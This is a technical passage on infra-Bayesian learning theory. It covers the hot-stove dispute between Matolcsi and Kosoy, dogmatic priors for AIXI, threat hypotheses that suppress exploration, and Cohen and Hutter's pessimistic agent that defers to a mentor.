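Finding the best policy for a mixture is at least as hard as planning for a single hypothesis, since a prior may put all its weight on one hypothesis. Exact optimisation is therefore NP-hard in general for the simplex, the cube and the equations whose outcome coefficients depend on the arm. Even when planning is easy for each hypothesis alone, the agent must still find one policy that balances performance across all of them.

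Evaluating a given policy is easier because the agent can find the minimum for each hypothesis separately. For 20 hypotheses with two corners each, it has to check only 40 corners. Checking the mixture's combined set instead could involve about a million, since that set can have a corner for every way of picking one corner from each hypothesis.

The fast learner of Kosoy and Pathak avoids the search for the best policy and comes close to the best mixture value for any prior, but their theorem guarantees this only over very long horizons. In the smallest case, with one-dimensional arms and outcomes, rewards between 0 and 1 and the most favourable geometry, their explicit bound on the loss stays above 1 per round for more than two billion rounds. No learner can lose more than 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative until then. The learner may do much better in practice, because Kosoy and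 Pathak didn't try to make the constants in their proof small. Still, with equal weights on G and I, testing the risky machine was worthwhile from 11 rounds on, and an asymptotic bound doesn't guarantee that a learner will get such short-term choices right.

States also make computation harder. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a 2013 proof that, for general convex sets of environments, even computing the worst case of one policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves that the problem remains NP-hard when all the uncertainty comes from a single unknown factor. Rectangular sets are easier because the agent can work out the best action state by state. But the agent can't simply apply this method to a mixture, because the combined set usually isn't rectangular.

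Minimising regret can be computationally harder than applying the maximin rule. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard even if nature chooses separately for each state and action, the case where maximin planning is easiest. Minimising infra-regret avoids this difficulty when there is only one hypothesis, because it is then the same as following the maximin rule.

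Appel and Kosoy bound regret for a much wider range of problems, including ones with states, but they don't address computing time. It is still an open question whether Kosoy and Pathak's methods can produce fast learners for those problems.

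## The hot stove dispute: what happens when the world is kinder than expected

A learner with low infra-regret earns at least roughly the reward that its best true hypothesis guarantees. This guarantee applies to total reward, so it can leave individual actions undetermined. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi argues that it leaves too much undetermined. His example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand.

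Suppose an agent expects an adversary, Murphy, to control whatever it can't predict. On a rainy day it stubs its toe, which doesn't surprise it, and it stays away from the stove. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, and still stays away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so Murphy wouldn't have given it both just to burn it. The agent has no plan for such luck, and it might as well touch the stove.

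Matolcsi calls the story somewhat unfair because it requires more good luck than any of the agent's hypotheses can explain. But he also gives numerical examples in which the guarantee lapses in this way.

### How luck loosens the guarantee

In the main cases, a bad observation adds 10 to the agent's loss and a good one adds nothing. The agent also chooses between two actions, one that adds nothing and one, called touching the stove, that adds 1. The observations don't in fact depend on the agent's actions, so touching the stove is a *dominated* action, meaning that whatever the agent observes, its loss would have been lower if it hadn't touched the stove.

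Suppose an agent touches the stove in every round as long as the observations alternate between good and bad, starting with good. The first time the pattern breaks, the agent permanently stops touching the stove. Each of its hypotheses gives a range for the chance of a bad observation, and Murphy picks a value from that range in every round. For simplicity, the range is the same for both actions.

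If the range goes up to 1, Murphy can make the agent lose 10 a round by making every round bad. To keep the agent at the stove, Murphy would have to make every other round good, and the agent would then lose only $5+1=6$ a round. Murphy therefore breaks the pattern immediately, and the agent's infra-regret is the loss from a single touch. A range that goes up to at least 0.99 gives nearly the same result.

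If the range stops below 0.99, Murphy can't keep the pattern going for long. Each further pair of observations fits it with probability below 0.99, so the infra-regret is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^2}{1-0.99\,\gamma^2},$$

which is about 0.002 for $\gamma=0.99999$ and goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The policy therefore learns every hypothesis in the class. Yet in a world where the observations really do alternate, it touches the stove in every round for ever.

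This agent still does better than its guarantee, losing 6 a round in the alternating world. The only hypothesis true of that world is the one that allows everything, and it guarantees a loss of no more than 10 a round. If a share $f$ of all rounds is bad, an agent that always touches the stove loses $10f+1$ a round. This is more than 10 only if $f$ is above 0.9, so at or below that share, low infra-regret under total ignorance doesn't rule out touching the stove every time.

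Ordinary learning theory has the same gap. If every hypothesis assigns bad observations a fixed probability, a long alternating sequence is very unlikely under all of them, so a learner can behave badly after such a sequence and still have low regret. Matolcsi finds the policy contrived and sees no reason why anyone would end up with it, but even a contrived counterexample shows that low infra-regret alone can't rule out the behaviour.

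### Better hypotheses close part of the gap

A richer class of hypotheses can include the alternating pattern itself, and the policy above then has high infra-regret. But the class will still leave out other patterns. Matolcsi uses the *square-free* numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1. Suppose round $n$ is bad if $n$ is square-free and good otherwise. The first ten rounds are bad except for rounds 4, 8 and 9, and in the long run $6/\pi^2$ of the rounds, or about 61 percent, are bad. No machine with finitely many states produces this sequence.

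An imprecise hypothesis can still capture part of it, for example that every fourth and every ninth round is good, with the others left to Murphy. Suppose an agent touches the stove whenever the history matches the square-free sequence. If Murphy produces that sequence, the agent loses about $6.08+1=7.08$ a round. Whether Murphy would do so depends on what else the hypothesis allows:

| Rounds that must be good | Murphy's best without the trick | Loss with the trick | Does low infra-regret rule out constant touching? |
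|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.08 | No |
| Every fourth | 7.5 | 7.08 | No |
| Every fourth and every ninth | 6.67 | 7.08 | Yes |

With the last hypothesis in the class, constant touching would give the agent an infra-regret of about 0.41, so a learner with low infra-regret can't touch the stove every round. It may still touch it in up to about 59 percent of rounds, because the sequence is better than the hypothesis guarantees by 0.59 per round. If the agent also has a hypothesis under which every 25th and every 49th round is good as well, the limit falls to about 19 percent. Each regularity the agent can represent leaves less luck unexplained, which lowers how often it can touch the stove and still have low infra-regret.

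In a shorter post, *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to an agent that has to guess each bit of the square-free sequence. If its class includes the hypothesis that every fourth bit is 0, the agent is sure to guess at least a quarter of the bits correctly. But those needn't be the fourth bits, since an agent that always guesses 1 gets 61 percent of the bits right while missing every fourth one.

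Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the fourth bits. Kosoy disagrees because a wrong guess might make other bits easier to guess, and what matters is how well the agent does overall. This is a fair reply if the agent has to allow for such effects. The stove example has no such effects, and the agent that touches the stove loses 1 each time.

### Why a limit on average bad luck doesn't settle it

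Matolcsi considers covering all kinds of luck at once with a family of hypotheses, one for each of many values of $c$. Under each hypothesis, the stove always burns and the agent's average loss from everything else is at most $c$ per round. An agent in a kind world would then learn that a hypothesis with a low $c$ is true. It would still expect the worst within that limit, so it would have reason to protect its hand.

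The difficulty is choosing the period over which to average. A hypothesis might require at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds. But if good and bad rounds come in longer and longer runs, every hypothesis with a fixed period eventually turns out to be false.

The hypothesis could instead limit the agent's discounted loss over its whole life. Matolcsi objects that it would then depend on the agent's own $\gamma$, while learnability requires the hypotheses to stay the same as $\gamma$ approaches 1. He illustrates the problem with a stove that burns the agent $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$ times and from then on turns things to gold. With $\gamma=0.999$ that is 500 burns, about half of the agent's effective life. A more patient agent would need proportionally more burns, so the test would still take up about half of its effective life. If the number were fixed at 10,000, a patient enough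 agent could test the stove in a small fraction of its effective life.

A third option helps in some cases, though Matolcsi sees none. A hypothesis can limit the discounted loss for *every* discount factor above some threshold, without mentioning the agent's own. This works for runs that double in length, because the discounted share of bad rounds then stays close to one half for all patient agents. It fails if the runs grow much faster. If each run is 100 times as long as all earlier runs combined, up to about 95 percent of an agent's total weight can fall on a single run, which may be good or bad depending on $\gamma$. A true limit must allow for the bad runs, so it hardly restrains an agent whose $\gamma$ puts most of the weight on a good one. Matolcsi's objection therefore holds for sufficiently irregular worlds, but not for every world with growing runs.

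### False promises in Morse code

The policies so far have low infra-regret but needn't be optimal. In Matolcsi's last case, the policy with the highest mixture value can also waste a lot of time at the stove if the prior is bad.

He first describes an ordinary Bayesian agent that has tested the stove and found no connection between touching it and the observations. Then the agent notices that the good and bad observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of 1,000 good rounds if it keeps touching the stove until round 1,000. The agent does so and gets nothing. A new message says the promise was a lie and offers 10,000 good rounds for touching the stove until round 10,000, and so on.

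Suppose the prior gives a fairly high weight to hypotheses under which such promises are true, and all other hypotheses make the messages very unlikely. After reading a message a few times, the agent thinks it at least as likely as not that the promise is true. A touch in round $t$ costs 1 now and may save 10 around round $10t$, so it seems worthwhile as long as

$$\tfrac12\times10\,\gamma^{9t}>1 .$$

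This holds until about round $0.18/(1-\gamma)$, or round 17,900 for $\gamma=0.99999$. The rounds before then make up about 16 percent of the total weight however patient the agent is, so its regret doesn't go to zero.

Each promise concerns a fixed number of rounds, so none of the hypotheses contains a trap, and the class is learnable. But the learnability theorem doesn't protect the agent here, because none of its hypotheses includes the world of endless false promises.

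Giving an infra-Bayesian agent a hypothesis of total ignorance, which is true in every world, doesn't help either. Murphy could have made every round bad and would not have given that up to send messages, so total ignorance drops out when the agent updates, as in the meteor example. The agent then acts on the hypothesis that promises come true. The guarantee that total ignorance provides, a loss of at most 10 a round, was never at risk.

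A better prior might prevent this. If the prior favours simple hypotheses, a rule that rewards the agent for obeying messages should have no great advantage over one that rewards it for doing the opposite. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved something similar for ordinary prediction in 2011. They showed that Solomonoff induction, which weights all computable hypotheses by their simplicity, learns that every even bit is 0 whatever the odd bits are, so messages in the odd bits can't keep misleading it. Matolcsi doesn't know whether the result carries over to agents whose actions affect what they observe, and thinks the problem is much the same for Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents.

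### Is touching the stove exploration?

Kosoy first replied that Matolcsi had misread the agent's behaviour. An agent that touches the stove is testing hypotheses under which doing so is sometimes good, and it couldn't learn without such tests. The test looks foolish because readers already know the answer. People who experimented with chemicals may have looked foolish too, but their work led to fertilisers, medicines and plastics.

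Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring. It had burned its hand many times, which would normally guarantee that it stayed away from the stove, but then some good weather removed that guarantee. He conceded that this might be unavoidable but still found it weird.

Exploration explains some of the touching. A learner that tests the stove at growing intervals keeps touching it forever, but in a shrinking share of rounds. The policy for the alternating sequence touches it in every round and would stop only if the pattern broke. This constant touching isn't exploration, and Kosoy's first reply doesn't cover it.

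Kosoy then conceded that a bound on infra-regret doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't do it without a reason. An algorithm like UCB acts on a plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if that hypothesis favoured touching. IUCB, for example, never touches the stove in the alternating case, because leaving it alone has the better guarantee under every hypothesis.

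Kosoy pointed out that the argument needs one more assumption. A hypothesis can have several optimal policies, and an algorithm that picks one of them may pick one that is careless after good luck. For example, under total ignorance, an agent that touches the stove only after a good round has the same worst-case value as one that never touches it, because Murphy will never provide a good round.

### Adding noise to rule out carelessness

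Game theorists know this problem from zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy only has to secure the value of the game. As Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) note in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, a player whose opponent makes a big mistake may therefore give back everything gained from it. The usual remedy is to assume that players sometimes tremble, choosing every action with at least some tiny probability. Every situation then has some chance of arising, so players benefit from preparing for all of them. The refined equilibrium is the limit of the resulting equilibria as the probability of trembling goes to zero.

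Ordinary expected utility also leaves some choices undetermined. Siniscalchi, in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, observes that someone who gives an event zero probability is indifferent beforehand about what to do if it happens. An infra-Bayesian agent can be indifferent even about what to do after events that its hypotheses allow, as long as Murphy had a worse option.

Kosoy proposed calling a policy *robustly optimal* for a hypothesis if it is a limit of policies that are optimal when the hypothesis includes a little noise. With noise, a good round can happen by accident, so an agent that touches the stove after a good round loses a little on average, and its policy is no longer optimal. Kosoy suggested requiring a learner to converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis, or for one close to it.

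The kind of noise can matter. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called "matching pennies on Christmas day". One player secretly chooses heads or tails and may also give the other a dollar. The second player wins a dollar for guessing the choice. Giving the dollar away is always a mistake, so a second player who always guesses heads after receiving one still secures the value of the game. Some kinds of noise don't rule out this strategy, but noise that makes costlier mistakes much rarer than cheaper ones does. A first player who gives away the dollar by mistake would then nearly always choose tails, because that costs less against someone who guesses heads, so the second player should guess tails.

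The stove is an easier case. If touching it never improves the observations, any noise that makes good luck possible gives the agent a reason to stay away.

### Why Kosoy withdrew the requirement

Kosoy soon noticed that the requirement makes no sense, because several hypotheses can be true at once and have different optimal policies. For example, hypotheses G and I can both be true of the risky slot machine, but no learner can converge to the optimal policies for both, because the best policy under G always plays the machine and the best policy under I never does.

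A weaker version of the requirement would let the learner converge to a robustly optimal policy for some *refinement* of the true hypothesis, meaning one that allows only some of the same environments. Kosoy showed how little this rules out with an example in which the true hypothesis is total ignorance. A bad observation carries a penalty of 1 and a good one carries none, and the agent can choose an action with a penalty of 0.1 or one with no penalty. The weaker requirement permits an agent to take the penalized action after every good observation, because under some refinement of total ignorance this is sensible, since the action might prevent a bad observation.

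If one assumed that the environment never responds to the agent's actions, the action that loses reward would be pointless under every refinement. But expressing this assumption would require hiding the agent's actions from Murphy, and Kosoy wasn't sure that the requirement would then be consistent. Kosoy guessed that it would be if the agent could make random choices that Murphy can't observe. But such choices would destroy, or at least limit, the theory's ability to handle problems like Newcomb's.

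Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent may never finish learning that the stove always burns. On this view, if the agent's prior is rich enough, there is always some way that touching the stove could improve the rest of the world, so the agent has to keep testing. The only exception is an agent that has a perfect model of its environment and so is never surprised.

This view explains why testing may never end, but not why it should take up much of the agent's time. A patient agent can keep testing in a share of its rounds that shrinks toward zero. The Morse code agent tests far more often because each time a predicted reward fails to arrive, it turns to a new hypothesis with a later reward, and the prior gives all of these hypotheses substantial weight.

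### Low regret and optimality after good luck

The answer to the dispute depends on whether a policy is optimal or merely has low infra-regret. Suppose the prior gives some weight to the hypothesis that every round has at least a 10 percent chance of being good, whatever the agent does. In the worst case under this hypothesis, the first 20 rounds are all good with probability $10^{-20}$. Planning to touch the stove after such a run therefore increases the agent's worst-case loss by a tiny amount. A learner can accept that increase and still have low infra-regret, but a policy with the highest mixture value must avoid even a loss this small, so it will leave the stove alone unless another hypothesis favors touching it.

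Matolcsi gives a similar result for ordinary Bayesian agents. If no hypothesis lets actions affect observations, and at least one gives every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability, the optimal policy never takes a dominated action. He adds that the result no longer clearly holds once some hypotheses let actions affect observations. In the infra-Bayesian example, too, a hypothesis that favours touching the stove after good luck needs only a tiny weight to offset a loss of order $10^{-20}$. The agent would then touch the stove as a test, as Kosoy said, though whether it tests sensibly depends on the prior.

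One modest hypothesis in the prior keeps an optimal agent from touching the stove pointlessly, though a prior that makes false promises credible could still lead it to do so. But finding an optimal policy is usually intractable, and Matolcsi expects real algorithms to achieve low regret at best. For those algorithms, his objection about what the theorems guarantee still holds. IUCB shows that a particular algorithm can behave sensibly anyway, but the regret bound doesn't imply this behavior, so it must come from how the algorithm works.

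Overall, Matolcsi considers the guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory, which requires the hypotheses to include a complete model of the environment. He thinks that to do better, the agent would probably need a very broad class of very detailed hypotheses, so that it could explain nearly all of its good luck. He doubts that anyone can usefully specify which classes are broad enough and still fit into an agent smaller than its environment.

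Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a rich and tractable prior exists. Kosoy thinks a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost works, and fails only because some problems are hard to compute. An agent could also represent hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do. Deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains, and Kosoy thinks such a prior probably explains this mathematically. The success of deep learning is good evidence that broad learning can be tractable, but weaker evidence about priors over imprecise hypotheses, where replacing a ball of outcomes with a simplex is enough to make fast learning NP-hard.

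## Where the caution remains

A rich and tractable prior would settle much of the hot stove dispute, but nobody has written one down. An infra-Bayesian agent with a less rich prior assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open, so it can miss opportunities that would be obvious to an observer.

### Regularities that no hypothesis states

Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, put such a case to Kosoy and Appel. The even bits of a sequence come from a fair coin, and another agent chooses the odd bits. There is some reason to suspect that this agent chooses 1 slightly more often than 0. A risk-averse person might make a small bet on 1. An agent whose only hypothesis allows the odd bits to be anything will never bet on them, because in the worst case it loses every time.

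Kosoy added that an agent with a credal set doesn't make small bets in any case. If it values money linearly and can bet once, its best choice is always to bet as much as it can or nothing. (Intermediate bets can be best for the more general sets that updating produces, which also carry constants.)

Suppose the agent can bet one unit at even odds on each odd bit, and 55 percent of the odd bits are 1. Always betting on 1 would win an average of 0.1 units per bit, so after a million odd bits the agent has missed about 100,000 units by not betting. It has seen all of those bits, so it has plenty of evidence, but it has no hypothesis under which earlier odd bits are a guide to later ones.

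Appel's answer was to add a sharper hypothesis, which makes the cautious betting plan described earlier worthwhile. Say that under the new hypothesis each odd bit is 1 with a chance of at least 0.55, and the agent bets until its losses exceed its wins by 10. It then loses at most 10 units to an opponent who wants to beat it. If the new hypothesis is true, the agent stops by mistake with probability at most

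$$\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^{10}\approx0.13,$$

so it wins at least 0.087 units per bit on average. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, this plan beats never betting from 116 odd bits on. With a weight of 0.01 on the sharper hypothesis, it takes about 11,400.

The agent takes longer to benefit from weaker regularities. If the chance of a 1 is 0.51, the agent needs a limit of 50 to keep the same risk of stopping by mistake, and about 2,900 odd-numbered bits to come out ahead with equal weights. The average win per bet is a fifth as large, and the agent needs 25 times as many bets.

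Appel's answer works for exactly those regularities that some hypothesis captures. Suppose each odd bit repeats the previous odd bit with probability 0.6. Half of the odd bits are then 1 in the long run, so hypotheses about a bias towards 1 don't help. Betting on repetition would win 0.2 units per bit, but an agent that has only those hypotheses will never try it.

### When the unknown is harmless

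Some readers find the worst case a strange default because the parts of the world people don't understand are rarely adversarial. One reader with a background in physics expects to do worse with unexplained noise than with full understanding, but expects the noise to bring some good luck as well as bad. In infra-Bayesian terms, this reader assumes that undiscovered laws constrain Murphy.

That is a sensible assumption for a person, but the agent can use it only if one of its hypotheses expresses it. The limit on average bad luck that Matolcsi examined would be such a hypothesis, but it fails in worlds that are irregular enough.

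The same reader thinks of Murphy as a stand-in for entropy, which tends to return things to a low-value, disordered state. The comparison fails for arrangements that are worse than disorder, because a random disturbance helps in those cases. A minefield is worse than an empty wasteland, and someone who scores below 20 percent on a quiz with five options per question would do better by guessing.

An agent following the maximin rule may choose to randomize its own actions. Guessing at random scores 20 percent on average whatever the answer key is, provided Murphy can't foresee the guesses, so an agent with no idea of the answers will guess at random. But suppose the agent could instead shake a machine that is set to answer badly. If it has a hypothesis under which shaking scrambles the settings at random, it has a reason to try. If its only hypothesis allows shaking to produce any settings,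 the worst case is that the machine gets every answer wrong, so the agent doesn't shake it.

*Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning* asks whether an infra-Bayesian agent would see any point in learning what people want if Murphy always provides the worst possible environment. The concern is that learning more can then lower the best case but can't raise the worst case.

This isn't true in general, as machines A and B showed. Suppose a guest likes either tea or coffee, and the agent doesn't know which. Serving one at random pleases the guest half the time. Asking once and then serving the right drink pleases the guest nearly always, whichever drink Murphy picked, so asking raises the guarantee. Asking would be pointless if the guest's taste could change arbitrarily every day, or if nothing could please the guest. A plain maximin agent that considers an unpleasable guest possible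 therefore has no reason to ask. In a mixture, the hypothesis that nothing pleases the guest affects every option equally, so it doesn't change the agent's choice, and the agent asks.

### Burning energy so that Murphy can't use it

Threats are a different source of caution. A reader of the original posts worried that if Murphy needs resources to do harm, the agent would want to destroy them. For example, the agent might burn all the energy it could find to leave less for a hostile superintelligence that may exist.

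Appel replied that the way to answer such questions is to write down the formula behind Murphy. Suppose there are two hypotheses. Under the threat hypothesis, with weight $w_0$, the worst that can happen depends on how much energy is available. Under the normal hypothesis, with weight $w_1$, the world behaves roughly as one would expect. Acting normally is worth 0 under the threat hypothesis and 1 under the normal one. Burning energy is worth $x_0$ and $x_1$. The agent therefore acts normally as long as

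$$w_1(1-x_1)\;\ge\;w_0x_0 .$$

The left side is the weighted loss from burning energy in a normal world, and the right side is the weighted gain from burning it in a threatening one.

Suppose burning energy is worth 0.3 under the threat hypothesis and 0.2 under the normal one. If the threat has a weight of 0.05, burning loses $0.95\times0.8=0.76$ in expectation and gains only $0.05\times0.3=0.015$, so the agent acts normally. It would burn the energy only if the threat's weight were above about 0.73. A plain maximin agent burns it however unlikely the threat is, because burning guarantees 0.2, whereas acting normally could yield nothing.

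The mixture agent still takes precautions with small downsides. If burning a little energy lost the agent 0.001 in a normal world and gained it 0.05 in a threatening one, the weighted loss would be 0.00095 and the weighted gain 0.0025, so the agent would do it. Appel expected that the best policy in practice would be to act normally and start burning energy only if things went badly. This is better than always acting normally or always burning energy, as long as the harm comes slowly enough for the agent to respond.

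The critic who expected the agent to see a hostile superintelligence in whatever it didn't understand gave the example of an experiment on an unfamiliar particle. If a badly secured computer processed the data, the critic argued, the agent would expect the particle to take over the computer and might blow up the laboratory. But the energy inequality applies here too, and an agent with a reasonable prior won't blow up the laboratory, though one that gave most of its prior weight to the hypothesis that the particle is hostile might.

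### Do this or be doomed

Other threats require a particular sequence of actions. Suppose that under each of the agent's hypotheses, a different sequence earns nearly 1 and anything else earns nearly 0. Following the sequence required under hypothesis $i$ is then worth about $w_i$, the prior weight of that hypothesis, so the agent obeys whichever threat has the most weight. Appel pointed out that this choice depends sensitively on the prior, as it does for AIXI.

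The reader who asked about energy wondered whether this was a form of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which the stakes of an incredible threat or promise are so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify giving in. Limiting utility to the range from 0 to 1 removes the enormous stakes. A threat with a weight of one in a million can change the value of a policy by at most one in a million, so it can affect the agent's choice only between policies that are otherwise almost equal in value.

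A larger threat can stop exploration altogether. Take the safe and risky machines again and add a doom hypothesis, D, to G and I. Under D, the safe machine pays 0.5 until the agent plays the risky machine, and from then on neither machine ever pays again. Testing can gain at most 0.2 per round under G, and it loses 0.5 per round under D. If

$$0.5\,w_D>0.2\,w_G ,$$

the agent never tests. With a weight of 0.01 on G, a weight of just over 0.004 on D is enough.

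More patience doesn't help, because doom lasts as long as the benefits of a good machine do. Without D, any positive weight on G justified a test if the horizon was long enough. Adding D makes the class unlearnable, because a patient agent has to play the risky machine early in its life to do well under G but has to avoid it to do well under D.

### A Bayesian agent that never explores

Hypothesis D contains only one environment, so taking the minimum over it has no effect. If G also contained only one environment, in which the risky machine always had a 0.7 chance of paying, an ordinary Bayesian would face the same inequality. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a threat of this kind can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

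They start with any computable policy $\pi$ and AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$ of all computable environments. They construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives $\nu$ a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the original mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, for some small $\varepsilon$.

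While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so no experience changes their relative weights. A deviation earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in the original mixture, which makes it worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times1<\varepsilon .$$

The agent therefore sticks to $\pi$ whenever it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threat has a weight of about 91 percent, and an agent whose policy is to play a machine that pays 0.5 will play it forever. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior a *dogmatic prior*. In one of their examples, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, worse than random guessing.

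This doesn't contradict the theorem that optimal policies learn every learnable class. A dogmatic prior gives every computable environment some weight, as the theorem requires, but the class of all computable environments is not learnable. Leike and Hutter note an exception to their result. The Bayesian policy becomes optimal in the long run if all the environments are finite-state processes that are *ergodic*, which rules out mistakes the agent can never recover from, and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction, and describes the priors at risk as mixtures over environments where the agent may be unable to recover from a mistake.

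The 91 percent weight on hell is hard to dismiss as absurd, because AIXI's weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. Leike and Hutter show that a language that produces the dogmatic prior needs very few extra bits to run programs written in the original language, only four for $\varepsilon=0.1$. They consider such languages unnatural, but know of no accepted definition of a natural one.

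Adding exploration to AIXI can fix the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists dogmatic priors as an obstacle for AIXI and mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. An agent that uses Thompson sampling sometimes draws a hypothesis without the threat and acts on it. An agent that always acts on its most favourable hypothesis would also act as if there were no threat. But if the threat is real, these agents lose everything. Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring version of AIXI has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

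Threats can therefore suppress exploration without any worst-case reasoning. The prior determines how much weight a threat gets, but the maximin rule can make the agent treat the threat as more harmful. In the energy example, suppose only one in ten of the possible uses of the energy under the threat hypothesis would do harm. A Bayesian who considered all these uses equally likely would value acting normally at 0.9 under that hypothesis and would never burn the energy for 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes the harmful use and values acting normally at 0.

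### Heaven, hell and a safe door

If a trap is real, caution may be the right response. Hutter's two environments differ only in which door leads to heaven and which to hell. No policy has low regret in both, because by the time the agent learns where its door leads, it can't go back.

A mixture agent goes through whichever door is more likely to lead to heaven. If it puts a weight of 0.7 on the environment where heaven is on the left, it goes left and ends up in hell with probability 0.3. A Bayesian does the same, since each hypothesis is a single environment. If there is also a third door, behind which the agent gets 0.6 forever, a plain maximin agent takes it, because tossing a coin between the other two guarantees 0.5 at best. The mixture agent still goes left, because 0.7 is more than 0.6.

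The prior that makes an agent willing to try an unfamiliar machine can also make it willing to risk hell. To keep the agent from taking this risk, a designer could put both environments into one imprecise hypothesis. The agent would then assign no probabilities to them and take the third door. But it would be just as cautious about any harmless uncertainty the designer handled the same way.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps a big open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory. The real world is full of traps, death being the most obvious, and neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do about them. Infra-Bayesian theorems about learning apply only to learnable classes, so they don't address this question.

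### Pessimism as protection against traps

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses worst-case choice for the opposite purpose, to keep an agent from trying new things. The agent has a prior over precise environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it collects the most probable environments, in order, until their total probability exceeds a fraction $\beta$, then applies the maximin rule to that set.

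Suppose the agent gives probability 0.95 to an environment where the risky machine pays out with probability 0.7, and 0.05 to the environment in D. With $\beta=0.9$, its set contains only the first environment, so it plays the risky machine. With $\beta=0.96$, the set also contains the environment in D, so it plays safe. A mixture agent would play the risky machine, because the weighted gain of $0.95\times0.2=0.19$ is larger than the weighted loss of $0.05\times0.5=0.025$. Cohen and Hutter's agent counts a threat fully if it is in the set and ignores it otherwise.

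Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a catastrophe that nobody knows how to define. It relies on an environment much like the one behind the dogmatic prior. This environment matches the true one until $E$ happens, and then the reward is 0 forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the two make the same predictions, so the evidence never counts against the threat. If $\beta$ is high enough, the threat stays in the agent's set, and the agent avoids causing $E$. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

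$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is the weight of the threat relative to it. $E$ must also be easy enough to compute that the threat is among the agent's environments.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If the true environment has a weight of 0.01 and the threat has a weight of 0.00001, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting someone else control the agent at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over.

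Such an agent would hardly explore on its own, so it also has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws an environment and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value in that draw exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. If the mentor sometimes plays the risky machine, for example, the agent can see that no disaster follows and start to play it too.

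Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time. They give no bound on how long this takes, because traps make regret bounds impossible in general.

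When Cohen remarked that the two lines of work looked similar, Kosoy replied that they address different problems. Cohen and Hutter use pessimism to avoid traps but assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't assume this and, to a first approximation, has nothing to do with traps. Cohen answered that the two agents still choose actions in similar ways, and Kosoy agreed that there might be a way to merge the theories. An agent based on the merged theory would need outside help as well as a prior. Kosoy's earlier work on traps, from 2019, also relied on an expert mentor, and it bounded the regret of an agent with finitely many precise hypotheses.

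### Giving up on a good option too early

Even without traps, threats or missing hypotheses, an agent that discounts the future may stop testing before it knows the truth. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and learns by trying different prices. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes Rothschild's result as showing that a seller who follows the optimal Bayesian policy is not certain to discover the true demand.

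A similar thing happens with the slot machines. Suppose the risky machine's chance of paying is fixed at either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability, and the safe machine pays 0.5. The best Bayesian policy is to play the risky machine until failures exceed successes by some limit and then play safe forever. The limit depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Stop when failures lead by | Chance of giving up on a good machine |
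|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ abandons a good machine forever in almost a fifth of cases, although its policy is optimal. After two failures in a row, it assigns a probability of about 16 percent to the machine being good, and it expects to lose more reward by testing the machine further than it would gain. Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's dependence on its prior to the same difficulty, since an agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting before it has explored enough.

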